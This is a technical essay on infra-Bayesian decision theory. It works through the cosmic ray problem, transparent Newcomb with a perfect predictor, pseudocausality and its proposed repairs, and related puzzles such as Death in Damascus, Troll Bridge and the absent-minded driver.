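In 2021 Appel argued that infra-Bayesian agents avoid this problem because of how they condition on their own actions. In Appel's version, going left is worth 0.4, going right is worth 0.5, and either is worth 0 if a cosmic ray caused it. The agent gives probability 0.999 to going left without a ray and 0.001 to going right because of one. Under ordinary conditioning, left is worth 0.4 and right is worth 0, so an evidential agent goes left.

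An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the outcomes that fit the action, without rescaling them, and values everything else at 1:

- left: 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006,
- right: 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999.

The agent goes right because its beliefs make going right so unlikely. This avoids the trap, but for a bad reason. By the same calculation, an agent that was sure it would go right, and faced no danger from cosmic rays, would value going right at 0.5 and going left at 1, so it would go left. Appel recognises this problem and gives the example of an agent that launches nuclear weapons because it was confident that it would not.

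Appel proposes that a hypothesis contain a separate probability distribution for each of the agent's choices, with Knightian uncertainty between them, rather than a single distribution that covers the choice. Appel considers two such hypotheses, and the agent is free to choose in both. In the first, going right actually causes the rays. In the second, a ray reverses the agent's choice one time in a thousand, whichever way it decides. For each action, the agent conditions both distributions as before and takes the lower value.

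| Hypothesis | Worth of left | Worth of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single distribution, left expected | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
| Going right brings on the rays | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| Rays strike rarely, whatever the agent decides | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

In the bottom row, going right has a value of 0.999 under the distribution in which the agent decides to go left, and all of that value comes from contradiction. Under the distribution in which the agent decides to go right, going right has a value of 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005. Murphy picks the lower value, so the agent evaluates going right using the distribution in which it is likely to go right. Contradiction dominates the calculation only if every distribution in the set makes the action improbable.

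Appel also justifies leaving the agent's choice uncertain in this way by comparing an agent that can read its own forecast and then act against it to an adversary with more computing power than the forecaster. Infra-Bayesianism uses Knightian uncertainty to deal with such adversaries.

### A difficulty with the solution

The values in the bottom row are slightly too high. An agent that decides to go right gets 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.4995, because it gets nothing if a ray hits. Appel's calculation gives 0.5005 because it treats a hit as the best possible outcome. It does this because an agent that goes left after a hit has contradicted the action "right".

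This makes no difference when rays are rare and equally likely whichever way the agent decides. But suppose a ray hits the agent 30 per cent of the time if it decides to go right. Deciding on right is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, less than the 0.3996 from deciding on left. Appel's calculation instead values right at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, so the agent goes right. The calculated value of going right increases with the chance of a ray, even though the actual value of deciding on right falls.

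A modeller can avoid this by conditioning on the agent's decision instead of the movement that follows. The ray is then part of the environment, so a hit causes no contradiction. With rare rays, left is worth 0.3996 and right 0.4995, so the agent still goes right. With a 30 per cent risk on the right, it goes left. This correction also makes the solution compatible with infinite Nirvana, which would make both actions infinitely valuable in Appel's set-up because either action has some chance of contradicting each distribution.

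### What does the work

Choosing policies instead of individual actions doesn't by itself solve the cosmic ray problem, because an agent that evaluates policies evidentially still goes left if it is confident enough that it will. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this because its hypothesis has a separate distribution for what would happen if it decided to go right.

The worst-case rule selects the appropriate distribution for each decision when contradictions count as the best outcome. An agent could instead look up the distribution for each decision in a table. Once the model includes rays in the environment, both methods give 0.3996 for left and 0.4995 for right. A Bayesian with such a table would also avoid the trap, as would a causal or functional agent.

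Infra-Bayesian agents can therefore avoid the evidential agent's mistake, but Appel's worked examples don't show that they always will. An agent with the hypothesis that going right causes the rays goes left, which is correct if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, the agent behaves just like the trapped evidential agent. An agent that has only ever gone right when a ray hit it can't tell from its observations whether the hypothesis is true.

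## Transparent Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor

In the cosmic ray problem, an agent can hold a false belief that its actions will never test. In a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the infra-Bayesian rule itself leads the agent to such a belief. Both boxes are see-through, so the agent knows whether the large one holds $1 million or nothing before it chooses to take that box alone or both. The small box still holds $1,000, and the predictor is never wrong.

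A policy specifies whether the agent takes one box or two if the large box is empty, and whether it takes one or two if the large box is full, so there are four policies. Policy (1, 2), for example, means taking one box if the large box is empty and two if it is full. The modeller has to specify which of these two choices the predictor predicts. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* covers both possibilities, and the rule finds the best policy in only one.

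### When the predictor asks about an empty box

In the empty-box variant, the predictor leaves the large box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes if it saw that box empty. Gelb sets the loss at 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1 million and 1 for $1,000. As before, an action that contradicts the prediction deletes the branch, which then adds no loss.

| Agent's policy (if empty, if full) | Murphy predicts (1, 1), box full | Murphy predicts (1, 2), box full | Murphy predicts (2, 1) or (2, 2), box empty | Largest loss |
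|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $1,000,000, loss 0.001 | Contradiction, 0 | Contradiction, 0 | 0.001 |
| (1, 2) | Contradiction, 0 | $1,001,000, loss 0 | Contradiction, 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | $1,000,000, loss 0.001 | Contradiction, 0 | $1,000, loss 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | Contradiction, 0 | $1,001,000, loss 0 | $1,000, loss 1 | 1 |

The agent chooses (1, 2), which is also the updateless answer. This policy would give up $1,000 if the large box were empty, but that never happens. Murphy can show the agent an empty box only by predicting that it would then take both boxes, and the agent would make that prediction false by taking only one.

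A causal agent that sees an empty box takes both boxes, since leaving the $1,000 behind gains nothing. The predictor foresees this, so the causal agent always finds the box empty. An evidential agent that sees an empty box cannot complete its calculation, because it is certain that anyone who would take only the empty box never sees it empty, and so it would have to condition on an event of probability zero.

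### When the predictor asks about a full box

In the full-box variant, the predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. "Transparent Newcomb" usually means this variant. The loss is now 0 for $1 million, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing.

| Agent's policy (if empty, if full) | Murphy predicts (1, 1) or (2, 1), box full | Murphy predicts (1, 2), box empty | Murphy predicts (2, 2), box empty | Largest loss | Loss if the prediction is right |
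|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $1,000,000, loss 0 | $0, loss 1 | Contradiction, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | Contradiction, 0 | $0, loss 1 | Contradiction, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | $1,000,000, loss 0 | Contradiction, 0 | $1,000, loss 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | Contradiction, 0 | Contradiction, 0 | $1,000, loss 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The best policies differ between the last two columns. With a correct prediction, (1, 1) and (2, 1) both earn $1 million, so an updateless agent takes one box if it sees the large box full. The infra-Bayesian rule instead ranks (2, 1) and (2, 2) equal first, so an agent following it takes both boxes if the large one is empty and is indifferent between taking one or both if it is full.

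The trouble comes from a false prediction that the agent cannot expose. Suppose the agent's policy is (2, 1) and Murphy predicts (2, 2). The large box is empty because the predicted policy would take both boxes if it were full. The agent sees the empty box, takes both boxes, as both policies require, and leaves with $1,000. This doesn't contradict the prediction, because the two policies differ only when the large box is full, and the prediction ensures that the agent never sees it full.

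Repeating the game changes nothing, because Murphy can make the same false prediction in every round. Gelb concludes that the agent learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy, and that it can have low regret on this model whether it takes one box or two when both are full.

A real predictor would give the tied policies different payoffs, $1 million a round for (2, 1) and $1,000 for (2, 2), so the agent's winnings depend on how it breaks ties. If the scale runs up to $1,001,000, as in the empty-box variant, the two policies still have equal worst cases. But when Murphy predicts one-boxing from a full pair, (2, 1) has a loss of 0.001 and (2, 2) has a contradiction, which counts as 0. An agent that broke ties in one natural way, by choosing a policy that is never worse and sometimes better, would therefore wrongly choose (2, 2).

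With a small change to the problem, the agent is no longer indifferent but makes a clear mistake. Suppose that, before seeing the boxes, the agent may decline to play and receive $2,000 instead. Playing (2, 1) against a perfect predictor would earn $1 million, but the rule assigns playing a worst-case value of only $1,000, so the agent declines. Infinite Nirvana does not help either, because the agent has exactly zero chance of reaching it.

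### Pseudocausality

Kosoy and Appel exclude such cases with a condition they call pseudocausality. Its newer form applies to a decision problem, and its older form, from 2020, applies to a hypothesis.

The newer form compares policies by what would happen if the predictor predicted them correctly. Let

- supp(ν^π) be the set of complete courses of events that have positive probability when the agent follows π and the predictor knows it,
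- C(π*) be the set of courses of events in which every action agrees with π*, whatever the agent observes.

Gelb calls a problem pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

if supp(ν^π) ⊆ C(π*), then π is also optimal.

In words, every inferior policy must differ from π* in at least one situation that arises under the inferior policy. If one didn't, Murphy could treat an agent that follows π* as though it followed that inferior policy, and the agent's actions would never contradict this.

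The full-box variant has two optimal policies, and both fail the test:

- For π* = (1, 1), consider the inferior policy (1, 2). Its only course of events is an empty box from which the agent takes one box and gets nothing. An agent that follows (1, 1) would act in the same way if the box were empty.
- For π* = (2, 1), consider the inferior policy (2, 2). Its only course of events is an empty large box, both boxes taken and $1,000. An agent that follows (2, 1) would also take both.

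The 2020 form applies to a belief function Θ and its pairs (m, b) of weighted measure and offset. Let F(π′) be the set of outcomes an agent could reach by following π′. A hypothesis is pseudocausal if, for all policies π and π′,

if (m, b) ∈ Θ(π) and supp(m) ⊆ F(π′), then (m, b) ∈ Θ(π′).

The condition requires that if a distribution can result from one policy, and every outcome in it is consistent with another policy, then it can also result from that other policy. In the full-box variant, Θ(2, 2) contains the distribution in which the large box is certainly empty and the agent takes both boxes. This distribution is consistent with (2, 1), but with a perfect predictor Θ(2, 1) contains only a full box and $1 million, so the hypothesis fails the condition. To satisfy it, the modeller would have to add the empty-box distribution to Θ(2, 1), and Murphy would then choose it.

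These definitions are not equivalent, because the empty-box variant passes the newer test but fails the older one. It passes the newer test because its only optimal policy is (1, 2), and each of the other three policies leads to an action that (1, 2) would not take. It fails the older test because policy (1, 1) leads to a full box and $1 million, which is consistent with (2, 1), yet a correctly predicted (2, 1) agent finds the large box empty. Adding the missing distribution would let Murphy give $1 million to an agent that should get $1,000. Murphy never uses that option, so the rule still finds the right policy.

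The older condition excludes every false prediction that the agent cannot expose, whereas the newer one excludes only those that could make an inferior policy look as good as the best one. Kosoy now reserves "pseudocausal" for problems that meet the stricter condition and calls those that meet the weaker one "stable". Gelb's theorem about repeated play requires only stability. But stability depends on the payoffs, so changing only the size of the prizes can make a stable problem unstable.

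### Appel's rule of thumb

Appel offered a simpler test in 2020. A perfect predictor causes difficulty when the agent can only bring about a good situation by being willing to make it worse, but not when the agent can only prevent a bad situation by being willing to make it worse.

An agent that sees an empty large box is in a bad situation, and leaving the $1,000 makes it worse. But an agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 in that situation never faces it. Soares and Fallenstein's case of the researcher with the virus has the same structure, since a trader that would refuse to pay never faces the demand. In cases like these, a false prediction can hurt the agent only by putting it in the bad situation, where the agent acts on its real policy and refutes the prediction.

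Finding the box full is a good situation, and taking only that box then costs the agent $1,000. A false prediction here hurts the agent by keeping it out of that situation. Parfit's hitchhiker works in the same way. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and drives them to town only if he predicts that they will pay him once they arrive. Paying makes a good situation slightly worse, but a traveller who would not pay never gets to town. If the driver wrongly predicts that an honest traveller would refuse, the traveller stays in the desert and cannot prove him wrong. Appel confirmed that this puzzle also falls outside pseudocausality when the predictor is perfect.

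The infra-Bayesian rule can therefore support a policy of resisting threats more easily than a policy of earning rewards by keeping one's word. This asymmetry is awkward because a predictor that rewards trustworthy agents is at least as easy to imagine as one that blackmails them.

Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal, even though the agent pays $100 on heads to make a prize possible on tails. The predictor does not control the coin, so the agent faces the decision half the time whatever the prediction. In XOR blackmail, a payer wrongly predicted to refuse still receives the letter if there are termites, so this problem is pseudocausal too.

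### Repair by noise

An imperfect predictor can also create that chance in the full-box variant. Gelb supposes that, with probability e, the predictor fills the large box even though the agent would take both boxes on seeing it full. If Murphy predicts (2, 2) for an agent whose policy is (2, 1), the large box is full with probability e, and when it is, the agent contradicts the prediction by taking only that box.

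This is not enough in a single round. Suppose the loss is 0 for $1,001,000, 0.001 for $1 million, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. A mispredicted (2, 1) agent has an expected loss of (1 − e) × 0.999, because the branch with the full box disappears and contributes no loss. A correctly predicted (2, 2) agent has the same expected loss, because it gets $1,001,000 when the box is full by mistake, which also contributes no loss. With e = 0.01, both policies have an expected loss of 0.989.

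Over several rounds, the policies separate. A contradiction deletes the whole course of events, including the losses from other rounds. Suppose the agent plays n rounds with policy (2, 1) and Murphy mispredicts it in k of them. The course of events escapes contradiction with probability (1 − e)^k. It then includes k rounds with a loss of 0.999 and n − k rounds with a loss of 0.001, so the expected loss per round is

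(1 − e)^k × [k(0.999) + (n − k)(0.001)] / n.

Murphy chooses the k that makes this largest. Gelb gives the results for one and two rounds and the limit as the number of rounds grows. The other figures below, for e = 0.01, are calculated from her set-up and do not appear in her post.

| Rounds (n) | Murphy's best number of false predictions (k) | Loss per round, one box if full (2, 1) | Loss per round, both boxes if full (2, 2) |
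|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.903 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

From the second round on, the agent strictly prefers (2, 1). In a short game, Murphy mispredicts every round. In a longer game, each false prediction adds less to the average loss but still reduces the whole of it by 1 per cent, so Murphy makes at most about 100 false predictions. Beyond roughly 98,800 rounds, even one false prediction would lower the average loss, so Murphy makes none. The agent's loss is then 0.001, which is the true loss of an agent that receives $1 million every time.

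The loss per round converges this quickly partly because a contradiction deletes the losses from earlier rounds. If a contradiction instead gave the agent the best reward only from that moment on, as in the bounded version of Nirvana, Murphy would mispredict towards the end of the game, and the earlier losses would still count. After 1,000 rounds, the loss per round would be about 0.099 instead of 0.037, and it would still fall towards 0.001, but more slowly.

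The kind of error also matters. Only a predictor that sometimes fills the box for a predicted two-boxer gives the agent a chance to show that the prediction was false. Occasionally leaving the box empty for a one-boxer does not help, since an agent falsely predicted to take both boxes would still never see a full one.

With infinite Nirvana, one round is enough, however small e is. The right kind of noise therefore makes the problem pseudocausal in both versions, but the bounded version also needs repetition.

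Adding noise to the model is justified if the predictor really makes such mistakes. If the predictor is perfect, adding noise changes the problem slightly. The answer to the noisy problem may also hold for the original, but the infra-Bayesian rule does not give that answer for the original, so the modeller needs another reason to accept it.

### Repair by exploration

Appel and Kosoy also considered making the agent unpredictable to itself. The agent forms an intention, and then a random device occasionally makes it do the opposite. Learning agents often take such random actions, called exploration, to find out about options they would otherwise neglect. The predictor tries to predict the agent's intention and also knows when the device will reverse it. The agent goes to Nirvana if its intention, rather than its action, differs from the prediction.

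Suppose the agent intends (2, 1), Murphy predicts that it intends (2, 2), and exploration happens 1 per cent of the time.

1. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes from a full pair and leaves the large box empty. The agent takes both, as predicted, and gets $1,000.
2. When exploration is due, the predictor expects the agent to reverse its supposed intention and take only one box from a full pair. It therefore fills the large box.
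3. The agent sees the full box and intends to take it alone. The device makes it take both, but the intention already contradicts the prediction, so the agent reaches Nirvana.

The false prediction now has a 1 per cent chance of exposure, just as with a noisy predictor. With infinite Nirvana, that chance is enough to make the agent prefer (2, 1). In the bounded version, the agent also prefers (2, 1) in a single round, but only narrowly. If contradictions are worth $1,001,000, the worst case for (2, 1) is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, and for (2, 2) it is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

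Exploration lowers a (2, 1) agent's average payoff from $1 million to $990,000, even when the prediction is right. When the device is about to reverse the agent's action, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent then takes only that box and gets nothing.

The repair also depends on the predictor knowing about the random device. If the predictor looked only at the agent's intention, a false prediction of (2, 2) would leave the box empty in every round, whether or not the agent explored, and the agent's intention on seeing the empty box would always match. Random behaviour therefore exposes the false prediction only if the predictor responds to that behaviour by filling the box.

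### Repair by infinitesimal chances

Another repair changes the mathematics of probability zero and leaves the agent and the predictor unchanged. It starts from noise of unknown size e. Suppose the agent knows that e is greater than 0 and at most 0.01, and that Nirvana is infinitely good. A false prediction is then worth infinity to a (2, 1) agent however small e is, but its value drops to $1,000 at e = 0.

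Infra-Bayesian theory requires closed sets, which contain the limits of their convergent sequences. Closing the set of environments adds the case e = 0, and Murphy picks it.

Appel and Kosoy avoid this by recording whether Nirvana is possible separately from how probable it is. They use a surmeasure, which is an ordinary measure plus a label marking each course of events that ends in Nirvana as possible or impossible. If Nirvana is possible but has probability zero, they assign it an infinitesimal probability, written 0⁺, and still count it as infinitely valuable. In the limit, the false prediction then leaves the box empty with probability 1 and full with probability 0⁺. Murphy avoids the false prediction and predicts correctly, so the agent finds the box full and takes only that box.

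Changing the definition of distance gives the same result. If a measure that allows Nirvana never counts as close to one that excludes it, no sequence of measures that allow Nirvana can converge to one that excludes it. Appel and Kosoy proved that adding the missing limits under this notion of distance produces exactly the surmeasures, so the construction is less arbitrary than it may look.

However, this approach requires an infinite Nirvana reward. An infinitesimal chance of a finite reward is worth nothing, so the bounded version cannot use it. The approach also makes a difference of $999,000 depend on whether an event is impossible or has an infinitesimal chance, and an agent could not learn which is true from any amount of evidence.

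Kosoy has raised a similar objection to her own related rule. In that rule, the modeller adds a constant to every ordinary loss, which makes a contradiction more attractive because it still counts as 0. With 1 per cent noise, a constant of about 99 makes Murphy predict correctly even in a single round. As the noise e shrinks, the required constant grows roughly as 1/e, and with a perfect predictor no constant is large enough. Letting the constant grow without limit gives the updateless answer in every stable problem, without repetition. But Kosoy thinks the resulting rule is incompatible with learning, because its recommendations can jump when a probability changes by an arbitrarily small amount. A learner has only estimates of probabilities, so it could not rely on such a rule.

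### Repair by dropping the environments

The last repair does without Nirvana and without environments. The modeller writes down what happens to each policy when the predictor is right:

- Θ(1, 1) and Θ(2, 1) contain a full large box, one box taken and $1 million.
- Θ(1, 2) contains an empty large box, one box taken and nothing.
- Θ(2, 2) contains an empty large box, both boxes taken and $1,000.

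Appel and Kosoy call a belief function of this kind an acausal hypothesis. It must meet all their conditions for hypotheses except pseudocausality. Murphy has only one option for each policy, so the agent compares payoffs of $1 million, nothing and $1,000, and it takes one box when it sees that both are full.

This repair is closely related to surmeasures. Appel and Kosoy proved that a modeller can translate any acausal hypothesis into one with infinitesimal chances of Nirvana and back. The example of unknown noise shows why. For every positive e, a false prediction gives the (2, 1) agent some chance of infinite reward, so the modeller can delete that prediction without changing any policy's value. If the modeller does this before taking the limit, only the full box remains for (2, 1). Taking the limit first removes the chance of Nirvana, so there is no reason to delete the false prediction.

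An acausal hypothesis handles a perfect predictor without noise, exploration or infinitesimals. It can do this only because it is a ready-made table that settles the predictor problem in advance, and a Bayesian could use the same table.

### Solved in 2020, failed in 2025

Appel and Kosoy's 2020 post on belief functions lists transparent Newcomb among the problems on which the theory matches updateless decision theory. Gelb later presents the full-box variant as the one example on which the theory fails. Both accounts are correct because they concern different kinds of hypothesis.

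The 2020 list relies on acausal hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy had shown how to convert a policy-dependent problem into a belief function that gives every policy its updateless value, after which transparent Newcomb presents no special difficulty. They acknowledged that this was cheating in a sense, since it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. In the same post, they explained why the set of hard-coded environments fails when the predictor is perfect, and they classed transparent Newcomb as pseudocausal only if the predictor has some chance of error.

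Gelb does not let her agent start from a finished table. In her models, a false prediction is removed only when an action contradicts it, so it remains if the agent never gets the chance to contradict it. This stricter approach is closer to what a learning agent could use, but it brings the problem back.

Neither result shows that infra-Bayesian theory solves the full-box variant in the sense that Kosoy's 2021 claim suggests. The theory does solve it by the weakest standard, which requires only that an agent with the right model give the right answer. If the theory must also represent the predictor as uncertainty about ordinary environments, it fails unless someone adds noise, suitable exploration or infinitesimals.

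### Whether an exactly perfect predictor matters

Kosoy defends pseudocausality as a reasonable limit on what to ask of an agent. Real agents are never certain which problem they face, so an agent that observes something its hypothesis rules out should conclude that the hypothesis is false and that it is in some other situation. On this view, it makes little sense for an agent's fate to depend on what it would do after such an observation. A critic replied that a good learner should handle these problems anyway. Kosoy answered that an impossibility theorem probably prevents this, but she did not offer a proof.

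Her argument explains why the full-box variant is hard for a learner, but not why it is an unfair problem. A full box is impossible only for an agent that would take both boxes on seeing it full, and it is certain for a one-boxer facing a real perfect predictor. The variant also passes Yudkowsky's fairness test, since the contents of the box depend only on what the agent would choose. Pseudocausality looks more like a description of where the method works than an independent standard of fairness.

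The results also depend on the version of the theory. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension, uses hypotheses that describe the physical universe and the computations running in it, rather than only the agent's actions and observations. Kosoy expects a physicalist agent to take one box in a repeated full-box problem, but gives another case in which it might still depart from updateless theory. The agent sees a light that is always red, presses one of two buttons and then plays Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the box only if, for at least one of the buttons, the agent would take one box after seeing green and pressing that button. An updateless agent plans to take one box after green, which never appears, and takes both after red. A physicalist agent might take both after either colour, because it would treat a green light as proof that its whole picture of the world was wrong.

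A more practical defence is that no predictor is perfect. Whether this rescues the theory depends on how the agent represents the possibility of error. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about e and knows only that it lies between 0 and 0.01, the interval includes zero. In the bounded version, Murphy then picks e = 0, and the agent is again indifferent between (2, 1) and (2, 2). If the agent instead assigns probability one half to a perfect predictor and one half to a predictor with e = 0.01, Murphy cannot change these weights. Over 100 rounds, the expected loss per round is about 0.68 for (2, 1) and 0.99 for (2, 2), which breaks the tie, and the agent takes one box from a full pair.

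Breaking a tie is an easy test, though, and a nearly perfect predictor can be almost as troublesome as a perfect one. Suppose the agent can decline the whole game in advance and receive $500,000 a round instead. With e = 0.01, the bounded rule recommends playing only if the game lasts at least 69 rounds. If the predictor makes the helpful mistake once in a million rounds, the game has to last about 690,000 rounds. In any shorter game, the agent gives up half a million dollars a round to guard against a false prediction that it will almost certainly never be able to refute. The bounded rule's failure therefore extends beyond the unrealistic case of exact perfection, and fades gradually as errors become more common or the game gets longer.

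With infinite Nirvana, the failure occurs only when the predictor is perfect. A (2, 1) agent's policy is worth about $1 million if e is one in a trillion, but $1,000 if e is zero. Ahmed's complaint that it is irrational to care whether a predictor is infallible applies fully to this jump. Exact prediction is more plausible for software than for people, because a predictor could run a deterministic program on the observation "the large box is full" and see what it does.

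Schwarz rejects the updateless answer. He holds that with transparent boxes the rational choice is to take both, since this guarantees the agent $1,000 more than taking one. He accepts that nearly all one-boxers leave with $1 million and most two-boxers with $1,000, but he denies that this makes one-boxing rational. He thinks an agent that sees a full box has a decisive reason to take both, while an updateless theorist thinks it should take one. The bounded rule leaves the agent indifferent, because no full box ever appears in the worst case it plans for.

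## Cases with randomised choice, lost memory, endless prediction or a mathematical coin

In the problems so far, the agent follows a deterministic policy and remembers its whole history. The predictor gives little weight to the agent's actions in the distant future, and every branch could really have happened. Each of the following puzzles breaks one of these assumptions. Appel and Kosoy discussed most of them in 2020, often in only a sentence or two.

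### Death in Damascus

Death predicts whether a man in Damascus will stay there or go to Aleppo tomorrow, and waits for him in the predicted city. The man knows this, so whichever city he plans to be in, he would do better to choose the other. A causal agent can keep changing its plan without ever settling.

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, an infra-Bayesian agent with only these two policies is indifferent between them. A wrong prediction counts as the best outcome, so Murphy predicts correctly, and the worst-case value is 0 in either city.

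The man could escape half the time by tossing a coin, but a deterministic policy can't include a coin toss as part of the agent's own choice. Random policies also conflict with infinite Nirvana. Diffractor and Vanessa further object that a random policy assumes a private source of random bits that the rest of the world can neither observe nor affect, and an agent that is part of the world can't count on having one.

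They therefore put the random device in the environment. The agent's policy is to enter a specified input into the device, observe the bits it returns, and take the action specified for that result. Every step the agent takes is deterministic, and the hypothesis describes how good the device is.

In the version that Appel and Kosoy list among the problems the theory solves, the man has to pay for the coin. Suppose it costs 0.1, and his policy is to buy it, stay in Damascus on heads and go to Aleppo on tails. Death can predict this policy but may not be able to predict the toss.

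| Random device | Worst-case chance of survival | Value of buying it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin that Death cannot predict | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Coin with a chance of heads anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Coin whose result Death knows in advance | 0 | −0.1 |

The man buys either of the first two coins, because going straight to a city is worth 0, and declines the third. Murphy can't do better by predicting that he will go straight to a city, because buying the coin would immediately contradict that prediction. Deterministic policies are therefore enough for this problem, as long as the model includes the device.

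Aryal and colleagues let the agent itself randomise. Their program compares policies, including random ones, and passes the chosen policy to the environment. They state, without giving figures, that the same approach behaves optimally in Death in Damascus, an asymmetric version of it and a coordination game, and that some of these need random policies. The claim is plausible. If the man chooses Damascus with probability p and Death guesses Damascus with the same probability, as their perfect predictor does with one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, the man survives with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, where he survives half the time.

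### Troll Bridge

An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the version Appel and Kosoy discuss, the bad reason is exploration, meaning that the agent crosses only because a random device overrode its intention to stay.

They stipulate that the agent always knows which action it meant to take. Its intention then passes through the random device, which occasionally reverses it. Suppose that crossing safely is worth 1, staying is worth 0, being blown up is worth −10, and the device reverses one intention in a hundred. The two intentions are then worth

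- cross: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99,
- stay: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−10) = −0.1.

The agent intends to cross. If it evaluated actions instead of intentions, it could make the same mistake as in the cosmic ray problem. An agent that always intends to stay crosses only by accident, and every accident ends in an explosion, so it could conclude from experience that crossing is fatal. Appel and Kosoy's stipulation and the correction to the cosmic ray calculation both avoid this mistake by having the agent evaluate its intentions.

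This leaves out a harder version, in which the agent decides by searching for proofs and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while its proof system is inconsistent. Suppose the system could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent would then cross only if the system also proved the opposite, which would make it inconsistent, so crossing would lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, the system can turn this conditional argument into a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, so the agent doesn't cross. An accurate sense of its own intentions doesn't address this argument, which is about what the agent can prove.

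### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the absent-minded driver in 1997. The driver wants to take the second of two identical-looking exits, but when he reaches an exit he can't remember whether he has already passed one. In *absent minded driver dilemma*, an online introduction to the puzzle, leaving at the first exit pays $0, leaving at the second pays $4 and driving past both pays $1. As in a predictor problem, the driver's two decisions are linked, but the link comes from his bad memory instead of a predictor.

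If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is about $1.33. Without a random device, the best he can do is drive on every time and get $1.

Piccione and Rubinstein thought the driver would want to abandon this plan on reaching an exit. Under the plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he can give probability 0.6 to being at the first. If he now chooses a new p for this exit and any later one, his expected payoff is 0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p), which is highest at p = 1/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver does reason differently when planning and when acting, but that this creates no inconsistency.

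The conflict disappears if he chooses only for the exit he is at and takes his behaviour at the other as given. Driving on is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

Infra-Bayesian theory has trouble with this puzzle at an earlier stage, when representing the driver's bad memory. Its policies can respond to everything the agent has seen and done, so the driver could plan to pass one exit, leave at the next and collect $4, which his bad memory should prevent. Appel and Kosoy left the puzzle out in 2020 for this reason. Diffractor and Vanessa mention an absent-minded driver without a coin as a case they can model, but they are discussing the missing coin and don't explain how to represent the missing memory.

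Kosoy later proposed a modified version in answer to a question from Jobst Heitzig. Her usual approach, repeated play, doesn't help a driver who remembers nothing. In her version, he always remembers whether he reached the right destination, and he has a small chance of remembering an exit. She turns this into a predictor problem with three cases:

- With probability 1 − 2ε, a predictor decides at both exits by simulating the driver.
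- With probability ε, the driver decides at the first exit and the predictor decides at the second by simulating him there.
- With probability ε, the driver decides at the second exit and the predictor decides at the first by simulating him there.

The predictor thus makes the decisions that the driver would have forgotten. The puzzle remains only if the exits still look the same to the driver when he chooses. To earn $1.33 on average, he also needs a random device that gives independent results at the two exits, including in the simulations. If the device gave the same result at both exits, he would either leave at the first or drive past both, so he could not expect more than $1.

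Kosoy says, without giving a proof, that an infra-Bayesian agent learns the best updateless policy for this version, but that learning takes longer by a factor of about 1/ε. The chance of remembering gives the driver an opportunity to contradict a false prediction, as a predictor's occasional errors do for the agent in the transparent-box problem. This opportunity arises on about one journey in 50 if ε is 0.01, but never if ε is zero, so the theory does not cover the original driver, who forgets everything.

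### A predictor that looks for ever ahead

Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem every day without end, and the predictor fills the opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will take one box every day for ever. The updateless answer is to take one box every day and collect $1 million each time. Infra-Bayesian theory can't represent this predictor, because the predictor violates a continuity condition that every hypothesis must meet.

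Appel and Kosoy measure the distance between two policies by when they first act differently. If this happens at step t, the distance is γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so policies that differ only in the distant future are close together. Similarly, two courses of events are close if they agree for a long time. Under the continuity condition, a small change in the policy can cause only a small change in the set of outcome distributions that the belief function assigns to it. Two sets are close if every member of each is near some member of the other.

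Let π(n) be the policy of taking one box until day n and both boxes from then on. As n grows, π(n) converges to one-boxing for ever, but its outcome does not converge to the outcome of one-boxing for ever. An agent that follows π(n) finds an empty box on the first day, however large n is, while an agent that one-boxes for ever finds a full one.

A predictor that looks only 100 days ahead meets the condition. If the agent changes its plan for day 1,000,000, nothing changes before about day 999,900. A predictor may also consider the whole future, as long as distant days matter little. For example, it could fill the box with a probability that depends on all the agent's later choices but gives each day 0.9 times the weight of the day before. A plan to stop one-boxing after 100 days would lower the chance of a full box on the first day by about 0.003 percentage points.

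Appel and Kosoy need the condition to prove that a best policy always exists. Without it, a predictor could offer $1 million × (1 − 1/n) to an agent that will first take both boxes on day n, and nothing to an agent that never will. Whichever day the agent chose, the next day would pay more, so no policy would be best. They consider the condition fairly natural, because it means an agent can find out how a predictor will treat it by committing itself for a limited time.

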